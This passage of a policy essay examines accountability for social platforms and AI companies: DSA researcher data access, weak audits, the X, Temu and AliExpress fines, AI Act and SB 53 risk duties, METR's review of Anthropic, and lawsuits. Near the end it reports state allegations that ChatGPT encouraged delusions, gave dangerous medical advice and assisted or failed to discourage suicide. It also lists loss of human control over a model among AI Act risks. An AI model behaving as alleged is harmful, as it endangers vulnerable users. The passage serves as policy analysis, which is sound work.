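The companies could offer such samples voluntarily, but voluntary access has a poor record on social media. In 2021 Twitter gave academics a service that supplied up to 10 million posts a month. In 2023 it closed that service and ended free access to its API, which other software uses to collect posts. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) reports that the new prices reached $5,000 a month for a million posts and that the change ended many research projects. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers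 and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Burnat and Davidson also observe that platforms tended to restrict access within six months of introducing new AI features. The timing may be a coincidence, because the platforms were constantly introducing such features. Either way, the restrictions explain why campaigners want a legal right to data.

### How Article 40 works

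Article 40 of the DSA provides that right in two forms. For data that anyone can see on a platform, researchers apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep personal data safe. For data that the public can't see, they have to go through a regulator. This second route opened on 29 October 2025, and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure:

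1. A researcher from a recognised research organisation applies through an EU website. The application explains which systemic risk the project will study and why the data are necessary and proportionate, and the researcher promises to publish the results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve the request. It normally has 80 working days, or about four months.
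3. If it approves, the regulator sends the company a formal request and specifies how the researcher will see the data. For sensitive material this may be a secure system from which nobody can download anything.
4. The company can ask for changes if it lacks the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must offer an alternative, and the regulator makes the decision.
5. The company gives the researcher access, along with documents that explain the data.

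Besides posts, researchers can request other data listed in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), including individual users' histories, records of changes to moderation systems and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a feature to different users and compares them. Much of a platform's internal research consists of these tests, so Article 40 also partly meets the demand for disclosure. However, researchers can't get results from tests a company never ran, and Savage's experience at Meta suggests that lawyers may prefer not to have such results.

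Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026) point out in *Seeing in the dark* that the first step requires researchers to show that they need particular data before they have seen what the company holds. They may not know enough to ask for the right data, and a regulator could reject a broader request as disproportionate. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues don't have to be complete.

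### The fine on X

The European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first penalty under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers. The case concerned only public data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that X approved no applications in the first five months and only 4.7% in May 2024. Three employees worked on them part-time. X rejected researchers for being outside the EU, although the law does not require them to be inside it, and its terms banned them from collecting public posts with their own software. Meanwhile, X sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month.

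In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these failings and gave X six months to carry it out. A right that took effect in 2023 may therefore begin to work properly at X in 2027. An AI company could replace its models several times in that period, leaving researchers with data about a system that nobody uses any more.

Bekavac and Palmieri doubt that the plan will be enough. They compared the posts their invented accounts received with what Meta and TikTok supply through their official research tools. Meta's minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the Instagram posts. TikTok's tool gave researchers 32 of the 186 pieces of information that its website sends with a post, and left out most signs of how TikTok had treated the post. Between 18 and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the rules, which makes them the posts that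 researchers who study harmful content need.

They could find this out only because they had collected the posts independently. Nobody can make the same comparison for other people's chatbot conversations, so researchers might never notice if OpenAI supplied an incomplete set.

Stravato Emes (2026) argues in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that even complete records would leave a gap. A log can show that a girl received a series of body-image videos at 11 p.m., but not whether she had searched for them or how she felt afterwards. Stravato Emes proposes asking volunteers for short, frequent reports on their mood and comparing these with what the platform showed them. Chat records are more informative here, since people often tell a chatbot how they feel. But when a user closes the app after a conversation about suicide, the transcript doesn't show whether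 the chatbot's last answer helped.

### ChatGPT under Article 40

Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Google's search engine was already in this category, and the research group AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

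The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear whether Article 40 covers them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for including them, because OpenAI must assess the risks of its search service and of "related systems", which may include the chat function. Snapchat is a precedent against including them, because the Commission designated its social network but not its messaging service.

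How useful the new right will be depends on the answer. The simpler route is of little use here because it covers public data, and almost nothing ChatGPT writes is public. A researcher with the example query about suicidal planning would need the slower route, and the regulator would have to accept that this route covers ordinary chats. Otherwise, the researcher might get only conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web. That could leave out many people in distress, who are often looking for someone to talk to rather than for information online.

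Even the broadest reading of the DSA would not give researchers access to a model that OpenAI has not released, because the law regulates services that the public uses. If such a model is dangerous, only OpenAI's staff and any evaluators it chooses to admit could notice. Korbak was in contact with one of those evaluators as part of his job.

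## Audits, risk assessments and the duty of care

An auditor should be able to see what outside researchers can't. The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for audits and to give their auditors all relevant data, including data about their algorithms. The first audits came out at the end of 2024, and their record is mostly poor. The AI laws require less than the DSA does.

### The DSA's yearly cycle

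The DSA's duties come round every year, as Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. The platform assesses the systemic risks of its service, including those that come from its design.
2. It takes measures to reduce them.
3. It hires an auditor to check whether it has complied with the DSA.
4. It publishes the assessment, the audit and its response to the auditor's recommendations.
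5. The European Commission can investigate, and can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The third step is the weak one, because the platform chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it.

### What the auditors checked

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reviews all 19 audits from the first round. Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of them. On systemic risk, the auditors mostly checked that a platform had a written process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure. Only X received negative opinions.

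Auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties of four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the Commission was already investigating those services. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, lists 14 provisions that Ernst & Young (EY) left out of its Facebook audit for this reason. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows such omissions, and they are in the areas where an audit would be most useful.

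EY also let Meta interpret the law. The DSA tells platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, and it blocks those users for 24 hours. EY did not say whether that was strict enough. In its YouTube audit, EY gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms, the kind of system at the centre of Haugen's complaint about Facebook.

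Solarova and colleagues blame methods that come from financial auditing, where the auditor checks that a control exists and works on the day of the audit. An accounting control will probably work the same way tomorrow, but a feed keeps changing in response to its users. They cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to test accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who read TikTok's documents would learn that the app explains its recommendations, but would have to use the app to learn that some of those explanations were false.

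X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was the most critical of the first round. It found that X had not properly examined how its content recommendations, advertising and moderation affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and then hired another firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, but no rule stopped it from replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one.

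The 2024/2025 audit figures are hard to interpret. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits and finds that the share of negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% in a year. On the duty to identify systemic risks, 32% of the opinions were positive, 45% were positive with comments and 5% were negative, and in 18% of cases the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG calls the overall trend a steady improvement, but it audits platforms itself, and X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round.

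Stripchat, a pornography site, was the only service with a wholly positive audit, while Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions. In the first half of 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that Stripchat and three other pornography sites had broken the DSA. It criticised their risk assessments and their reliance on visitors to state their own age.

### Paperwork or changed conduct

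Haugen had expected little from risk assessments. Civil society groups that read the first batch complained that many reports focused on moderating posts and neglected platform design (Euronews, 2025). YouTube, for instance, discussed whether its design could addict children and listed its screen-time tools, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that it did not say whether the tools reduce the risk. Liberties and EPD, two European campaign groups, found the same gap more widely, since the reports give no baseline for measuring improvement. After three years of assessments, ECNL (2026), which works on civil society law, still asked whether they were "mere 'check box' exercises".

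The best evidence for this criticism concerns scam advertising. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a risk Meta had identified remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments, while scam advertisements appeared billions of times on EU users' screens. Meta can still contest the finding, but if it stands, Meta recorded the risk every year without doing enough about it.

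Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, raises a different problem, which better paperwork would not solve. In *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (Keller, 2024), she argues that these laws turn decisions about speech into a matter of compliance, like a bank's reports on its transactions. A government that regulates "systems" can easily end up making platforms suppress lawful speech. The procedures are also expensive, which favours large companies, and one moderator at a smaller platform told her that the team now spent too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe". Finally, companies focus on what regulators measure, so if a regulator tracks how quickly moderators deal with complaints, the moderators have a reason to rush the difficult ones.

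Keller accepts that if outsiders could not see how platforms work, the platforms would simply be assessing themselves. But she doubts that anyone knows which numbers would show success. Her objection is strongest for lawful speech that some people find harmful, and weaker for dangerous goods, where a laboratory can test whether a toy contains a banned chemical.

The defence also relies on a case about dangerous goods. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said such assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping. When the Commission had testers buy goods on the site, a very high percentage of the chargers they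 picked failed basic safety tests. Temu told Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, that the fine was disproportionate and did not reflect its current systems.

A €550 million fine on AliExpress followed in July. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had judged its moderation by a single measure that made the results look better than they were, much as Facebook had done with its 97% figure. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) concludes that risk assessments are becoming a real tool of accountability. Sarah K writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against the platforms, but the fines support her conclusion.

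The audits contributed little to the Commission's enforcement. Temu had not published one by December 2025, and AliExpress's first auditor had given no opinion on the duties in question. The Commission could punish Temu for its risk assessment, which the Commission's own tests showed was wrong. A regulator without the means to run such tests would probably have had to accept Temu's account.

Some companies have changed their conduct. Several platforms stopped showing any advertisements to minors after the DSA banned advertisements that target them by profiling. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after launching it without the required risk assessment. *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (Benton, 2026) reports that Meta made legally binding commitments in December 2026 to simplify its tools for reporting illegal content. In October the Commission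 accepted Temu's corrective plan, which promises "reliable metrics" according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), but it is too early to know the results. The changes that companies have already made followed a specific ban or pressure from the Commission, and the general duty to consider risk has produced much less visible change.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

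The EU's AI Act also requires some companies to assess systemic risks, but it defines the term differently. In the DSA, a systemic risk is an effect a service has on society, such as the spread of illegal goods or damage to children's well-being. In the AI Act, it is a large-scale danger that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act's code of practice, which companies may sign to show they comply, names four such dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

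A teenager's dependence on ChatGPT therefore falls mainly under the DSA, as far as it covers ordinary chats, while the AI Act covers a model's ability to help somebody make a virus, even if nobody has yet used it that way. OpenAI could assess the risks under one law very well and still miss the danger covered by the other.

California's SB 53 is narrower still, because it concerns only catastrophic risks, with the same high threshold as its protection for whistleblowers. The three laws compare as follows:

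| Law | What the company assesses | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Effects of a service on society | Compulsory yearly audit | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act | Dangers from a model's capabilities | No compulsory yearly audit; the Commission may test a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks | None required; the company must disclose any use of outside evaluators | $1 million per violation |

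Belli objects that under both AI laws the company chooses the method, decides what counts as harmful behaviour and publishes its safety framework without outside confirmation. He is right about SB 53, which punishes false statements but does not require a company to hire anyone to check for them. He is also largely right about the AI Act. Its code of practice goes further, since signatories promise to bring in independent evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and signatories may do without evaluators if their model is no more dangerous than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none.

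Belli's comparison makes the DSA look slightly better than it is. Platforms also write their own risk assessments under the DSA, and auditors have seldom questioned them in the compulsory audits. The Commission's power under the AI Act to test models itself is more promising, and resembles what it did with Temu's chargers. Testers can question a released model in the same way, although a chatbot's answers vary from one test to the next.

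If the White House accord of September 2026 lets each company choose and replace the promised outside auditor, the accord will have the same weakness as the DSA but, unlike the DSA, no fines.

### An outside review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has shown that an outside reviewer can examine a company more closely than the DSA's auditors do. Anthropic gave it access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster progress leaves less time to find safety problems in each new model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

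METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. EY never disagreed with Meta so directly, even though EY had a legal mandate and METR had only Anthropic's permission.

But the public can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers speed up. That is a better reason for secrecy than Facebook usually had, because a rival that learned the methods could make the danger worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers of the redacted report can't tell how much each motive counted. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version and settle the question, but neither Anthropic nor METR can give itself a regulator's authority.

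On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for this kind of acceleration. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If the filing misled investors, the financial regulator could act, as Haugen asked it to do over Facebook.

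### Free-speech limits in the United States

An American law modelled on the DSA would face a First Amendment objection that the European law did not. The amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply this to companies.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. A company that reports what it considers hate speech is giving an opinion on a controversial subject, unlike one that lists a food's ingredients.

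*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned another California law, one closer to Haugen's demand for systemic risk assessments. It required online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The same court held that this too was probably unconstitutional, because it pressed companies to judge and restrict lawful speech on the state's behalf. The court reached this conclusion even though the assessments were not public and went to the state's attorney general only on request. Keller had the same fear about European rules on "systems".

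AI companies could use these rulings more effectively against some disclosure laws than others. A state that asks how a chatbot's maker defines political bias is seeking the kind of opinion at issue in *X Corp.*, whereas whether a model gave testers working instructions for a nerve agent is mainly a question of fact. SB 53 mostly requires disclosures about catastrophic dangers and safety procedures, which should make it easier to defend. The AI rules most vulnerable to this objection would be those that require reports on misinformation or on what chatbots tell children, the subjects that the movement around Haugen cares about most.

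### The 2026 verdicts

A duty of care does not depend on reports in the same way, because a court can ask after an injury whether the company took reasonable steps. Juries have begun to do so under existing law. In the spring of 2026, El País reports, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and put minors at risk. In Los Angeles, Meta and YouTube lost a case over addiction. Haugen's documents helped parents connect their children's problems with what Meta knew, which helped start this litigation. Thousands of families sued, and the attorneys general of 41 states sued Meta in 2023.

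Haugen told a forum in Barcelona that the Los Angeles jury had set a penalty of $6 million for harm to one person. She then supposed that 150,000 American children had suffered similar harm:

$6,000,000 × 150,000 = $900,000,000,000

She rounded this up to a trillion dollars. The calculation assumes that all 150,000 children would sue and win, that every jury would award the same amount, and that the awards would survive appeal. Each child would have to show that the platform caused the harm, which is difficult when the child also had troubles at home or at school. If only one in ten won, and each received a tenth as much, the total would be $9 billion. Meta could pay that, but it would still have a reason to change its products.

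### Suits against AI companies

AI companies now face similar suits. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

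These are still allegations, but the claim about safety resembles the one that succeeded against Meta in New Mexico. The states may have an easier task in one respect, because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. They would still have to address whether ChatGPT caused the harm, since someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot may have been in danger before the conversation.

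A more basic limitation of liability is that damages can compensate a family for an injury but are of little use after an AI system has helped to cause thousands of deaths. The usual reply is that companies that expect to pay for harm will spend money to prevent it.

How well this works depends on how much the company can lose. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected cost is $500 million, so a company that had to pay in full would have reason to spend up to that amount on removing the danger. If the company is worth only $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million and it has a financial reason to spend only a fifth as much. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer can go bankrupt too. For the largest harms, the law would have to require precautions before launch, such as the nuclear-style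 planning Robinson wants.
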